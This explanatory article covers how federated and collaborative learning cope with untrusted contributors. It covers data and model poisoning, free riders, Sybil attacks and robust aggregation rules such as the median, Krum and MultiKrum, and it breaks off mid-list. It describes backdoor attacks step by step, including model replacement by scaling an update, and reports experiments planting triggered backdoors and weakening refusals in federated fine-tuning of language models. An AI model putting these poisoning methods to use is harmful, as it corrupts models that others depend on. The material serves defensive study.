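# Federated and collaborative learning with untrusted contributors: how trust is established without a central curator

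## What does a central curator do, and what is missing without one?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many people or organisations hold and do not hand over. Each contributor trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only an update, the resulting change to the model's parameters (the numbers that determine what the model does). A server combines the updates into a better shared model and sends it out again. Google researchers introduced the name in 2016 for training on mobile phones, and hospitals and banks have since adopted the method. Collaborative training over the internet is similar, but volunteers lend computing power, much of it from consumer graphics cards, to build a model that few of them could afford to train alone.

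Federated and collaborative learning both let people shape a model before anyone has checked who they are or what their data look like. Most of these people are probably honest. Some have broken software or mislabelled records, some want the finished model without doing the work, and a few may want to sabotage it. In ordinary training, a central curator deals with these problems before training begins. Federated learning has no curator, mostly for good reasons, so the problems have to be handled some other way.

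### The curator's two jobs

A company or hospital that trains a model in the ordinary way first copies all the data into one place. Whoever runs that place is the curator, who has to judge which data are fit to use and keep them all private.

According to the European Union's *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (2025), the curator assesses each source for completeness, credibility and age, repairs what it can, and leaves out data that stay below standard. Once the data are in one place, the curator can also compare records across sources, which catches mistakes that look normal within a single source. If one clinic records weight in pounds and nine others use kilograms, nobody at the first clinic will notice anything wrong.

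A central curator has to protect the privacy of the data it collects, and the difficulty of doing so made people want to do without one. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced federated learning with phones in mind. What people type on a phone includes passwords and private messages, and removing names from the collected data is weak protection because someone can still match the remaining details against another dataset. Medicine has a different version of the problem. There may be plenty of patients with a given disease in total, but as Boutros (2026) points out in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, their records are scattered across many health systems, and cost and regulation keep anyone from pooling them.

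People object to one party holding everyone's data, but hardly anyone objects to that party removing bad records. McMahan and colleagues were also careful not to overstate the privacy their method provides, writing that it still requires "some trust of the server".

### One round of federated averaging

The algorithm they proposed, federated averaging, runs in rounds. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, split a round into five steps:

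1. The server selects contributors. Phones typically qualify only while they are idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. Each selected contributor downloads the current global model, $w_t$, and a training program.
3. Each one trains its copy on its own data. It repeatedly computes the gradient (the direction in which the model's error grows fastest) and moves the parameters a small step the other way.
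4. The server collects the results and averages them, ignoring contributors that take too long.
5. The server applies the average to the global model, and the next round starts from there.

If $S_t$ is the group selected in round $t$, $n_k$ is the number of training examples contributor $k$ holds, $n$ is the total for the group, and $w_{t+1}^k$ is contributor $k$'s model after local training, the averaging step is

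$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k .$$

Since everyone started from the same $w_t$, this is the same as adding a weighted average of the updates $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$ to the old model:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta_k .$$

As a small example, three hospitals train a model whose single parameter is its estimate of how many days a patient stays. The current estimate is 4. Each hospital takes one gradient step on its own records, using squared error (halved, by convention) and a step size of 0.1, so its update is 0.1 × (its average stay − 4).

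| Hospital | Patients | Average stay (days) | Update | Weight | Weight × update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 6 | +0.2 | 0.1 | +0.02 |
| B | 300 | 8 | +0.4 | 0.3 | +0.12 |
| C | 600 | 3 | −0.1 | 0.6 | −0.06 |

The weighted updates add up to +0.08, so the new global estimate is 4.08. A curator with all 1,000 records would have found an average stay of 4.8 days and taken a step of 0.1 × 0.8, which is also 0.08. With one full gradient step per round, federated training therefore gives the same result as training on the pooled records.

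Real systems give up this exact match because sending a model back and forth is slow. McMahan and colleagues had each contributor take many local steps before reporting, which cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with taking one step per round. The contributors' models then differ, so averaging them might not work. They tested this on two networks for recognising handwritten digits, each trained for 240 steps on its own 600 images. The average performed badly when the networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it did much better on the full training set than either network alone. This is why every round begins by sending everyone the same model.

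The server in the example accepts each hospital's update and patient count without checking them. Suppose hospital A has 100 patients but reports 1,100. Its weight rises from 0.1 to 0.55, and the new estimate becomes 4.14. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026), a survey of attacks, lists training on a small dataset and claiming it is large as a way to collect bigger rewards.

### Phones, institutions and strangers

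How much this matters depends on who the contributors are, and three settings cover most of what people have built.

In cross-device learning, the contributors are phones or other personal devices. Google's keyboard, Gboard, is the standard example. Avent and colleagues put the possible population at up to ten billion devices, with 50 to 5,000 taking part in a typical round and 500 to 10,000 rounds needed to train the model. The server usually has no lasting identifier for a device and will probably use each one only once in a training task. At least 5% of the selected devices drop out of each round. The organiser therefore knows almost nothing about any single contributor, though one bad phone among thousands also has little effect on the model.

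Cross-silo learning joins institutions such as hospitals or banks. There can be as few as two, though *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) gives dozens or hundreds as more usual. The members' identities are known, so they can write duties into a contract and go to court over a breach, which is unrealistic with phone owners. But each member takes part in nearly every round and contributes a large share of the average, so a single dishonest or careless one can do serious damage, and it can adjust its behaviour as training goes on. A contract also does nothing about errors that a member has not noticed.

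In the newest setting, permissionless training, anyone with suitable hardware can contribute without approval. For *Agora* (2026), 330 contributor machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, spent 40 days training a language model with 8.6 billion parameters, alongside a small set of machines run by the organisers. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model whose contributors could likewise join and leave during training. Privacy was not the reason these projects did without a data centre. The *Agora* run used FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web text, so the data had already been curated. The open question was whether a stranger's machine had done the computation it reported. Singh, Lu and colleagues observe in *A Perspective on Decentralizing AI* that anonymity lets malicious actors poison a system without being held to account.

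### Who might send a bad update

Most bad updates probably come from people who mean no harm. Avent and colleagues describe a phone whose software scales up pictures from a low-resolution camera, and a user who accidentally marks a good recommendation as irrelevant. A bug can invert every pixel before training starts. Wrong labels are also common because careful labelling is expensive. *Robust Federated Learning against Noisy Clients via Masked Optimization* (2025) notes that deep networks can memorise incorrect labels, which makes them worse on new cases.

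Some malicious contributors only want to ruin the model. Others want to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on inputs the attacker has chosen. An image classifier might label all green cars as birds and get other pictures right, or a phone keyboard might suggest an attacker's chosen word to complete certain sentences. Backdoors are hard to detect because the model still does well on ordinary accuracy tests.

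An attacker can pursue either goal in two ways. In data poisoning, the attacker corrupts the training examples and lets the training program run as normal. In model poisoning, the attacker alters the training procedure or the update itself. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) introduced model poisoning as a separate class of attack. In the hospital example, if the records software refuses any stay longer than 30 days, someone at hospital A who falsifies records can push its update no higher than 0.1 × (30 − 4), or 2.6, while someone who edits the update can send 2,600. Every poisoned dataset results in some altered update, so data poisoning is a special case of model poisoning. Avent and colleagues conjectured that model poisoning is strictly stronger, but knew of no formal result. Defenders who want to assume the worst design for Byzantine contributors,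 who may send anything, through fault or malice, and may coordinate with each other.

Free riders want the trained model without doing the work, and have no interest in harming it. *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* (2025) treats them as rational users who stop following the protocol whenever that benefits them. It reports that training usually still converges with free riders present, but to a worse model, which is unfair to the contributors who did the work. Faking an update takes little effort. *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns* (2026) describes contributors who subtract the previous global model from the current one and send the difference. After the round above, a free-riding hospital would return 4.08 − 4.00 = +0.08, which looks like a sensible update. If two hospitals do this without disguising it, their identical updates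 expose them. Some free riders never train, while others have real data and behave honestly for the first rounds before they stop, which makes them harder to catch.

Any of these people may also run many accounts at once, a Sybil attack, so that one person counts as a crowd.

### Why the server cannot tell them apart

Hospital B sent +0.4 for 300 patients. It may run a rehabilitation ward where people do stay eight days, its software may count one stay twice when a patient changes wards, or an employee may have made the number up. The server receives +0.4 in all three cases.

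In this tiny model, the server can work backwards from B's update to its average of 8 days, since 4 + 0.4/0.1 = 8. McMahan and colleagues acknowledged a real leak of this kind in some simple language models, where the gradient reveals exactly which words a user has typed. But recovering the 8 doesn't show whether it is true. To check that, someone would have to open the records, or at least compare them with those of similar hospitals, which federated learning is designed to prevent. Protecting updates better makes checking harder. Under secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that gives the server only the sum of the updates, the server would see the combined +0.08 but not B's own update.

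Removing the curator to protect privacy also removes the quality check. *Data Pipeline Challenges of Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024), published jointly by the UK Responsible Technology Adoption Unit and the US standards institute NIST, states that there is often no observable difference between a malicious participant and an honest one with poor data. An organisation that cannot look at the training data cannot even tell whether it is in the right format. Earlier research had mostly avoided the issue. In the British and American governments' prize challenges on privacy-preserving learning, for example, the organisers supplied clean, unpoisoned data in an agreed format and spread it evenly among the participants.

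In *FedDQC*, Du, Ye and colleagues (2024) measured how much a model's performance can suffer when no one checks the quality of contributors' data. They fine-tuned Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on question-and-answer data divided among contributors, and made half of the data low-quality. The effect varied a lot by subject. With plain federated averaging, the score on biomedical questions fell from 0.750 with clean data to 0.681, the score on algebra problems fell from 0.299 to 0.205, and the score on a chemistry task fell only from 0.812 to 0.809.

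Most existing filters for such data need the whole dataset, so Du and colleagues had each contributor filter its own data. The contributor's copy of the model scores each question-answer pair by how much the question helps it predict the answer, and the contributor drops pairs with low scores. This brought the biomedical score back up to 0.751 and added about 1% to training time. The method works well against careless contributors but doesn't protect against malicious ones, because a malicious contributor runs its own filter and could skip it.

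### Google's new definition

The definition of "federated learning" has changed. In Avent and colleagues' 2019 definition, each contributor stores its raw data locally and does not exchange or transfer them. *Federated Learning in Practice*, a 2024 Google paper by Daly, Eichner and colleagues, drops the requirement that data stay local. Under its definition, a complete system should let contributors keep full control over their data, over which computations may use them, and over how far the results hide any individual.

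Google has since built a system that fits only the newer wording. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how phones running Gboard encrypt their training data and upload it to trusted execution environments, which are protected parts of a processor that can prove to outsiders which code they run. For a Japanese keyboard model, this system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days, while the older system had used 8.5 million phones over 38 days.

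The 2024 definition rests on four principles: transparency and control for the user, collecting as little data as possible, anonymous results, and privacy claims that outsiders can verify. All four protect the contributor from the operator. The paper gives much less attention to protecting the operator from contributors, although it does list mutual verification of code by phone and server as a goal for future systems. Even that would only establish which program the phone ran, and a person could still feed that program bad data.

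### What could stand in for the curator

The available substitutes for a curator evaluate a contribution without inspecting the data behind it. The server can compare updates and give less weight to those far from the rest. It can keep a small trusted dataset and favour updates that agree with it or improve the model on it. It can score contributors on their past behaviour, or require a deposit that they lose if they cheat. It can also require proof, from cryptography or protected hardware, that an update has certain properties or resulted from the prescribed computation.

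## How much harm can a few dishonest contributors do?

Every substitute for a curator takes computing time, reduces privacy or discards useful data, so an organiser needs to know how much harm dishonest contributors can do. A proof from 2017 shows that one dishonest contributor can take complete control of an averaged model. A 2021 study by researchers at the University of Massachusetts and Google found that an attacker with a realistic share of the phones in a large network does much less damage than earlier work had claimed. Both results are correct because they describe different systems, but the 2021 study is less reassuring than its main finding suggests.

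### One contributor can control an average

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, considered a server that receives a vector $V_i$ from each of $n$ contributors in every round and combines them with fixed weights, none of them zero:

$$F(V_1,\dots,V_n)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i V_i .$$

Their lemma states that a single Byzantine contributor who knows the other vectors can make $F$ equal any vector $U$ it likes. For the proof, let contributor $n$ be the Byzantine one, and let it send

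$$V_n=\frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U-\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\lambda_i V_i\Big).$$

The server multiplies this by $\lambda_n$ and adds the honest terms, which cancel, so $F=U$.

Federated averaging is a rule of this kind, with each contributor's share of the data as its weight. In the hospital example, B and C sent +0.4 and −0.1, which add up to 0.12 − 0.06 = +0.06 after weighting. Suppose someone at hospital A, whose weight is 0.1, wants the estimated stay to fall from 4 days to 3. The total has to be −1, so A sends (−1 − 0.06)/0.1 = −10.6. The server computes 0.1 × (−10.6) + 0.06 = −1, and the new estimate is 3.

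A's small weight gives no protection. A hospital with a thousandth of the patients would just send a number about a hundred times larger.

A doesn't need to know the other updates to sabotage the estimate. If A ignores B and C and sends −10, the total is −0.94 and the estimate falls to 3.06. Knowing the other updates lets A hit its target exactly, but A has control because the server accepts an update of any size. Blanchard and colleagues point out that the server could cancel the attack by setting the attacker's weight to zero if it knew which contributor was the attacker.

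### Attacks on a network of phones

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* that researchers had been testing against unrealistic attackers. Published attacks assumed that the attacker controlled up to 25% of contributors. For Google's keyboard, which has roughly a billion installations, 25% would be roughly 250 million phones.

They classified attackers by goal, by knowledge of the model, and by what the attacker can do to a device and how often. Two of the resulting threat models struck them as realistic for phones:

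- The attacker corrupts the data on some devices once, before training, and never sees the model. This needs no break-in, so they allowed it up to 0.1% of contributors.
- The attacker breaks into devices, sees the current model whenever the server picks one of them, and rewrites the update each time. This is much harder, so they allowed it up to 0.01%.

They then simulated both with plain averaging on three datasets: FEMNIST (handwritten characters, 34,000 simulated contributors), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes, 1,000 contributors) and Purchase (shopping records, 5,000 contributors). The server picked 50 contributors per round for FEMNIST and 25 for the others. The paper's introduction gives these accuracies:

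| Dataset | No attack | 0.1% poison their data | 0.01% alter their updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Poisoned data did little damage even though the attackers trained on far more data than honest contributors did. In the FEMNIST runs, each attacker used 20,000 mislabelled images, while a typical honest contributor had about 20 images.

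Shejwalkar and colleagues concluded that plain averaging is "highly robust" for production systems with many devices. One reason for caution is that a fall from 83.4% to 73.4% means that errors rise from about 17 in a hundred to 27, which most companies would notice. The paper's results section also gives losses for FEMNIST of about 5 points for poisoned data and 2 for altered updates, which don't fit the other figures. Finally, 0.01% of 1,000 or 5,000 contributors is less than one person, so only the FEMNIST column corresponds to an attacker with three or four whole devices.

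More importantly, their 73.4% is the highest accuracy the model reached in any round. Under plain averaging, their attacker multiplies its malicious update by a number as large as $10^{20}$, and they report that the model learns nothing further once the server picks one such contributor. The 73.4% is therefore probably close to the accuracy the model had reached before the server first picked an attacker. The operator could go back to a saved copy, but the finished model would be useless.

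### Why the lemma and the phone study agree

So the study confirms the lemma that an attacker succeeds when a dishonest contributor takes part and the server accepts updates of any size. The phones are safer only because dishonest contributors are seldom picked, whereas Blanchard and colleagues had every contributor take part in every round. With 0.01% of contributors dishonest and 50 picked per round, a dishonest one appears about once in 200 rounds, or two or three times in the 500 rounds of FEMNIST training.

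How much protection this gives depends on how many contributors the server picks each time, as a simple calculation shows.

| System | Dishonest contributors | Picked per round | Rounds with at least one dishonest contributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST simulation, 34,000 contributors | 3 or 4 (0.01%) | 50 | 0.5% |
| Phone network, 1 billion contributors | 100,000 (0.01%) | 5,000 | 39% |
| Hospital group, 20 contributors | 1 (5%) | 20 | 100% |

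Five thousand contributors per round is the top of the usual range for phone training. At that size, the same 0.01% would wreck an unprotected average almost immediately. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that picking more contributors per round made the attack on plain averaging worse. Phone training therefore needs some limit on what one update can do. In their tests, even a simple cap on update size kept the accuracy loss to about one percentage point or less at realistic shares of attackers.

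The other big difference is the share of contributors an attacker controls. Buying 100,000 hacked phones would cost $2.5 million at the study's estimate of $25 per device, and the attacker would still have to hide from malware scanners and pay engineers to keep up with changes in the app. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that anyone with such a network would make more money from stolen passwords or advertising fraud. In a group of twenty hospitals, one dishonest member already has a 5% share, 500 times what the researchers allowed the phone attacker, and takes part in every round.

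The study ruled out altered updates from institutions by argument, without testing them. The argument was that banks and hospitals sign contracts and employ professionals to maintain their software, so an outsider would have to break in and remain unnoticed. But the study tested poisoned data from the institutions' own customers, spread over 50 institutions, and found negligible effects.

The argument is reasonable for banks, but it doesn't cover strangers who lend their graphics cards to a public training run. The *Agora* run had 330 outside contributors. In a group of that size, one machine is 0.3% of the total, thirty times the share in the phone study, and its owner has signed no contract. Shejwalkar and colleagues also assume that the operator already keeps out fake accounts, which an open project cannot take for granted.

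### Planting a backdoor

All of this concerns attacks on overall accuracy. Shejwalkar and colleagues chose to study these because they affect every user and can be hard to spot. For example, a company whose model scores 80% may never find out that it could have scored 85%. But they mention in an appendix that mislabelled data can plant a backdoor even in a system with defences, though it has no effect on overall accuracy even in a system without them.

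The likely reason is that an attack on overall accuracy has to counteract the honest updates, which all move the model towards correct answers on ordinary inputs. A backdoor affects inputs that honest contributors hardly ever see, such as one odd sentence, so their updates do little to correct it.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed in 2018 how to plant one in a single round, with a method they called model replacement. It is the lemma with a better choice of target. The attacker proceeds as follows:

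1. It downloads the global model $w_t$ and trains it on a mixture of normal examples and backdoor examples, which gives a model $X$ that does the normal task well and also contains the backdoor.
2. It works out the difference $X - w_t$, which is the change it wants the server to make.
3. It multiplies the difference by $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the weight that the server gives to one contributor, and sends the result.

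The server multiplies by $\lambda$ again and gets $w_t + (X - w_t) = X$, plus whatever the honest contributors added. The attacker doesn't need to know the honest updates, because late in training they mostly reflect the peculiarities of each person's data and so mostly cancel out. An attacker who doesn't know $\lambda$ can raise their scaling factor a little each time and check whether the backdoor works.

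They tried this on image classification with 100 contributors, ten per round, and on next-word prediction with about 80,000 Reddit users, 100 per round. The factor was 100 in both cases. One attacker, picked once, immediately raised the model's accuracy on the backdoor to almost 100% without reducing its accuracy on the normal task. Ordinary data poisoning failed completely under the same conditions. The attacker could also plant ten backdoors at once. Each worked at least 90% of the time right after the attack, and normal accuracy fell by less than one point.

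In repeated attacks on the word-prediction model, 8 dishonest users out of 80,000 (0.01%) were enough to reach an average backdoor accuracy of 50%. Shejwalkar and colleagues later called that share realistic. Data poisoning needed far more users, although the paper's introduction gives 400 and its results give 2.5% (about 2,000).

These backdoors faded as honest users kept training the model and gradually overwrote them. They faded faster if the trigger was a common phrase or if the attack came early, when honest updates were still large and pointed the same way. But even a poorly chosen backdoor lasted more than 20 rounds after a single attack.

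Some researchers doubt that model replacement is feasible in practice. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls it highly effective but less realistic in working systems, and says a lone attacker's backdoor may vanish as training continues. Large deployments also commonly cap the size of updates, which prevents an attacker from scaling one up by a factor of 100.

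The cap does not rule out backdoors. In *Thinking Two Moves Ahead*, Wen, Geiping and colleagues (2022) attacked a system with such a cap, in which the server picked the attacker only occasionally. To keep later updates from overwriting its backdoor, the attacker uses its own data to imitate the other contributors and simulates several future rounds of averaging, up to nine for images. Before sending its update, it adjusts it until the backdoor still works at the end of the simulation.

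They tested it on CIFAR-10 with 100 users, ten per round, for 2,000 rounds. The attacker took part in 100 randomly chosen rounds among the first 500, so it sent 100 of the 20,000 updates. In one run, the backdoor still worked 60% of the time 1,500 rounds after the attacks stopped, compared with 20% for the method of Bagdasaryan and colleagues under the same cap. The gain varied by task. For next-word prediction, backdoor accuracy after the last attack averaged 31% over five runs, compared with 11% for the Bagdasaryan method. For judging the sentiment of tweets, the averages were 30% and 27%.

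This is good evidence that rare participation and a size cap don't rule out backdoors. It is weaker evidence about a network of a billion phones, because the attacker sent 0.5% of all updates, fifty times the share that an attacker controlling 0.01% of the phones would send.

### Measurements from 2025

Later benchmarks mostly assume stronger attackers still, so their numbers describe small groups better than phone networks.

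Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, compared seven attacks of this type, most of them backdoors, when four of twenty contributors were dishonest. Under plain averaging, the attacks' average success rates ranged from 76% to 91% on handwritten digits and from 42% to 56% on CIFAR-10, depending on how much the data differed between contributors.

BadNets, one of the simplest attacks, was also the most dependable. The attacker stamps a small pattern on some training images and changes their labels. Averaged over all the defences and settings that Zhang and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10, it succeeded 74% of the time, against 57% for model replacement and 5% for a method that alternates between planting the backdoor and hiding it. They attribute the difference to tuning, because the more elaborate attacks have many settings that need adjusting for each dataset. Model replacement also sometimes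 damaged the model so badly that an operator would have noticed.

Well-tuned model replacement, however, can do lasting harm. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks, gave the attacker 10% of contributors and tested the attack on two small language models, one trained on Reddit posts and the other on tweets. The backdoors worked more than 95% of the time and stayed at that level for 200 rounds after the attack stopped. The tweet model lost more than three points of ordinary accuracy when the attack began but recovered before it ended, so an operator watching accuracy would have seen a brief dip.

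### Language models

Organisations that fine-tune a large language model together usually keep the original model fixed and train a comparatively small set of added parameters, a technique called LoRA. The group may have as few as ten members, so one member's share is large. The few published experiments suggest that this makes backdoors possible without special techniques, but that one poisoned member out of ten is often not enough.

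In *FedGraph*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models of about 7 billion parameters with ten contributors, up to four of them dishonest. The dishonest contributors trained on poisoned examples and multiplied their updates by only 1.2. One goal was to make the model respond negatively whenever a trigger such as "Discussing OpenAI" appeared. When updates were combined by plain averaging, Llama 2 did so in 44% to 92% of cases, depending on the type of trigger, and responded negatively in at most 3% of cases without a trigger. Mistral was harder to corrupt, responding negatively in 7% to 38% of cases with a trigger.

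Their attempts to make the models answer harmful requests had a different result. Llama 2 complied with 43% to 57% of such requests when the trigger was present and 40% to 47% when it was absent, so the attack barely worked as a backdoor. The poisoned examples seem to have weakened the model's refusals in general, which is bad for users but easier to catch, since an ordinary safety test would reveal it.

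In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) measured how a backdoor's success depends on the number of contributors with poisoned data. They fine-tuned Llama 2 and a related model, Vicuna, on trivia questions with ten contributors, none of whom altered their updates. With 10% of the data poisoned in each case, the backdoor worked less than 1% of the time when one contributor had poisoned data and more than 60% of the time when four did.

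These experiments don't prove that one attacker in ten is harmless. At normal update sizes, the nine clean contributors dilute the tenth, but neither experiment let an attacker scale its update up tenfold, as model replacement would require in a group of ten equal members. The lemma applies to a language model as much as to a hospital's estimate.

The more worrying result in Zhao and colleagues' paper involves no dishonest contributors. They spread the poisoned examples over all ten datasets, as might happen if everyone had downloaded the same contaminated material from the internet, and every contributor followed the protocol. The backdoor, whose trigger could be as ordinary as the word "Firstly", worked between 93% and 99.5% of the time when 10% of the data were poisoned. With 2% it still worked more than 70% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary questions barely changed.

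## Can the combining rule discount bad updates?

One dishonest contributor can control an average because averaging puts no limit on the size of an update. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the influence of outliers. The server needs no extra data and doesn't have to know who the contributors are, so this is the least demanding substitute for a curator. It works well against crude attacks as long as most contributors are honest. Small, plausible malicious updates are harder to counter, and no rule can prevent all the damage they do.

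### Medians, trimming and size limits

The simplest robust rules handle each parameter separately. With the coordinate-wise median, the server takes the median of the changes that contributors propose for each parameter. With the trimmed mean, it drops the $b$ largest and $b$ smallest changes and averages the rest, where $b$ is the number of dishonest contributors the rule is meant to withstand.

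A size limit, or norm bound, applies to the update as a whole. The server measures the update's length $\lVert\Delta\rVert$ (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) and shrinks any update longer than a limit $M$:

$$\Delta' = \Delta \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{M}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}\right).$$

Clipping scales down any update longer than a limit $M$ without changing its direction. An attacker can therefore still push the model in any direction, but by a distance of at most $M$ before averaging. A limit that is too high gives little protection, and one that is too low slows honest learning.

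Suppose five honest contributors propose changes of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 to one parameter, which average 1.0. Two attackers join and each send 100. The mean of the seven values is 205/7, or about 29.3. The median is the fourth value in order, 1.1, and it would still be 1.1 if the attackers each sent a million.

Now both attackers send 0.5 instead. The median is 0.9, as far from 1.0 as before. Anyone reading the list would have deleted the two 100s, but 0.5 could easily come from an honest contributor with slightly unusual data. The median works without identifying the attackers because two extra values on one side can shift the middle by only one place. This protects the model only if the neighbouring honest values are close together.

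### Krum and MultiKrum

Blanchard and colleagues proposed a rule called Krum in the same paper as their proof about averages, and named it after a Bulgarian khan who fought the Byzantine empire. It compares whole updates and relies on honest ones lying close together. With $n$ contributors, of whom up to $f$ may be dishonest, the server does the following:

1. It computes the distance between every pair of updates.
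2. For each update $V_i$, it finds the $n-f-2$ nearest other updates and adds up the squared distances to them. The total is the update's score.
3. It applies the update with the lowest score and discards all the others.

The rule must count only near neighbours, because two attackers working together can beat a simpler rule that picks the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. In the example, one attacker sends 100 and the other sends 17.5, the average of all seven values. The 100 pulls that average far from the honest updates. The total for 17.5 is about 8,200, and every honest update has a total above 10,000, so the server picks 17.5.

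Here Krum scores each update against only its three nearest neighbours (7 − 2 − 2). The value 17.5 scores about 800, while the honest values score below 0.15. At most one of an attacker's three nearest neighbours can be another attacker, so an attacker can only get a low score by moving close to at least two honest updates.

Krum has two drawbacks. It compares every pair, so twice as many contributors means about four times as much work, and it throws away all but one contributor's training. MultiKrum fixes the second problem by averaging the $m$ updates with the lowest scores, often with $m=n-f$. (Blanchard and colleagues selected these one at a time, removing each winner and running Krum again. Later versions usually take the $m$ lowest scores at once.)

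The table applies each rule to the example, where the right answer is 1.0. In the last column, the attackers copy the lowest honest value.

| Rule | Both attackers send 100 | Both send 0.5 | Both send 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 29.3 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Median | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Trimmed mean, two dropped at each end | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Size limit of 2, then average | 1.29 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
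| Krum (lowest-numbered contributor wins a tie) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| MultiKrum, averaging five | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.86 |

MultiKrum excludes all the attackers in the first two columns. In the last column, the plain average does better than the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and MultiKrum. Krum selects one of the three identical values of 0.8 there because they are unusually close together. Still, the worst error in that column is 0.2, while the unprotected average has an error of more than 28 in the first column. Most organisers would accept the small error to avoid the large one.

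### The error that no rule can avoid

Practitioners have long preferred MultiKrum to Krum, although nobody had proved that MultiKrum was robust at all. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, supplied a proof and a single number for comparing rules, the robustness coefficient. For a combining rule $F$, it is

$$\kappa^*(F) = \sup \frac{\lVert F(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \bar{x}_S\rVert^2}{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\lVert x_i-\bar{x}_S\rVert^2}.$$

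Here $S$ is any group of $n-f$ contributors who might be the honest ones, and $\bar{x}_S$ is the average of their updates. The top of the fraction is the rule's squared error, and the bottom is the variance of the honest updates. The "sup" means the worst case over all possible updates and all choices of $S$. In the example, the median was off by 0.1 and the honest variance was 0.02, so the fraction for that case was 0.01/0.02, or 0.5. A coefficient of 1 means that, in the worst case, the rule's error equals the standard deviation of the honest updates.

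No rule can have a coefficient below $f/(n-2f)$. To see why, suppose that two of ten contributors are dishonest, and that eight updates are 0 and two are 1. If the attackers sent the 1s, the honest updates are all 0 and have no variance, so the rule must return exactly 0 to keep the coefficient finite. If the attackers instead sent two of the 0s, the honest updates are six 0s and two 1s, with an average of 0.25 and a variance of 0.1875. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so it returns 0 in the second case too. Its squared error is then 0.0625, which is one third of the variance, so the coefficient must be at least one third.

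Bareilles and colleagues have not calculated the exact coefficients of Krum and MultiKrum, but they have narrowed them to a range. With ten contributors and two attackers, the ranges are:

| Rule | Lower bound | Upper bound | For $n=10$, $f=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any rule | $\frac{f}{n-2f}$ | none | at least 0.33 |
| Krum | $\frac{n-2}{n-2f+2}$ for even $n$ | $(\sqrt2+1)^2\,\frac{n-f}{n-2f}$ | 1 to 7.8 |
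| MultiKrum, averaging $n-f$ updates | $\frac{4f}{n-2f}$ for $n>3f$ | $\frac{n-f}{n-2f}\left(\sqrt{\frac{n-2f}{n-f}}+\sqrt{\frac{2f}{n-f}}+\frac{f}{n-f}\right)^2$ | 1.3 to 4.4 |

Taking square roots expresses these worst-case errors in standard deviations of the honest updates. The error is 0.58 for the best possible rule, between 1 and 2.8 for Krum, and between 1.2 and 2.1 for MultiKrum. Because the ranges for Krum and MultiKrum overlap, the theory doesn't yet prove that MultiKrum is better in a group of this size, and the preference for it still depends on experiments.

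Both tables show that the harm an attacker can do is proportional to how much honest contributors' updates differ, so anything that brings those updates closer together also reduces the harm.

### Why half is the limit

The lower bound $f/(n-2f)$ rises quickly with the number of attackers. With ten contributors, it is 0.125 for one attacker, 0.33 for two, 0.75 for three and 2 for four. With five attackers, the denominator is zero. If five contributors send 0 and the other five send 1, it is impossible to tell from the values alone which five are honest.

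If more than half of the values lie in some interval, the median does too, so a minority of attackers cannot move it outside the range of the honest values. *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) extends this to whole updates with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. (Minimizing squared distances would give the ordinary average.) The server splits the updates into batches, averages each batch, and takes the geometric median of the batch averages. Averaging first reduces the noise in honest updates, but one attacker can ruin its whole batch, so most batches must be free of attackers.

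Chen, Su and Xu proved that their method withstands any share of attackers below one half. With $q$ attackers, its final error is at most about $\sqrt{q}$ times the best error achievable with none. The proof applies only when all the data comes from a single source and the loss function is bowl-shaped with one lowest point, which is not true of any large neural network. Krum's proof requires $2f+2<n$, where $f$ is the number of attackers and $n$ the number of contributors, so with ten contributors it covers at most three attackers.

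The limit applies to accounts rather than people, so someone who can open accounts freely can turn a small minority into a majority. Every rule described so far then works in the attacker's favor. For example, by submitting the same update from most of the accounts, the attacker can set the median to any value, and the honest updates become the outliers.

### Keeping several models

There is one way past the half limit that doesn't require trusted data, which is to stop insisting on a single answer. If five contributors send 0 and five send 1, the server can't tell which is right, but it can return both and be sure that one of them is. Statisticians call this list-decodable learning, and Liu, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *LiD-FL*, adapted it to federated learning. Their server keeps a list of $q$ models, and each round has five steps:

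1. The server picks one model from the list and one contributor, both at random, and sends the model to that contributor.
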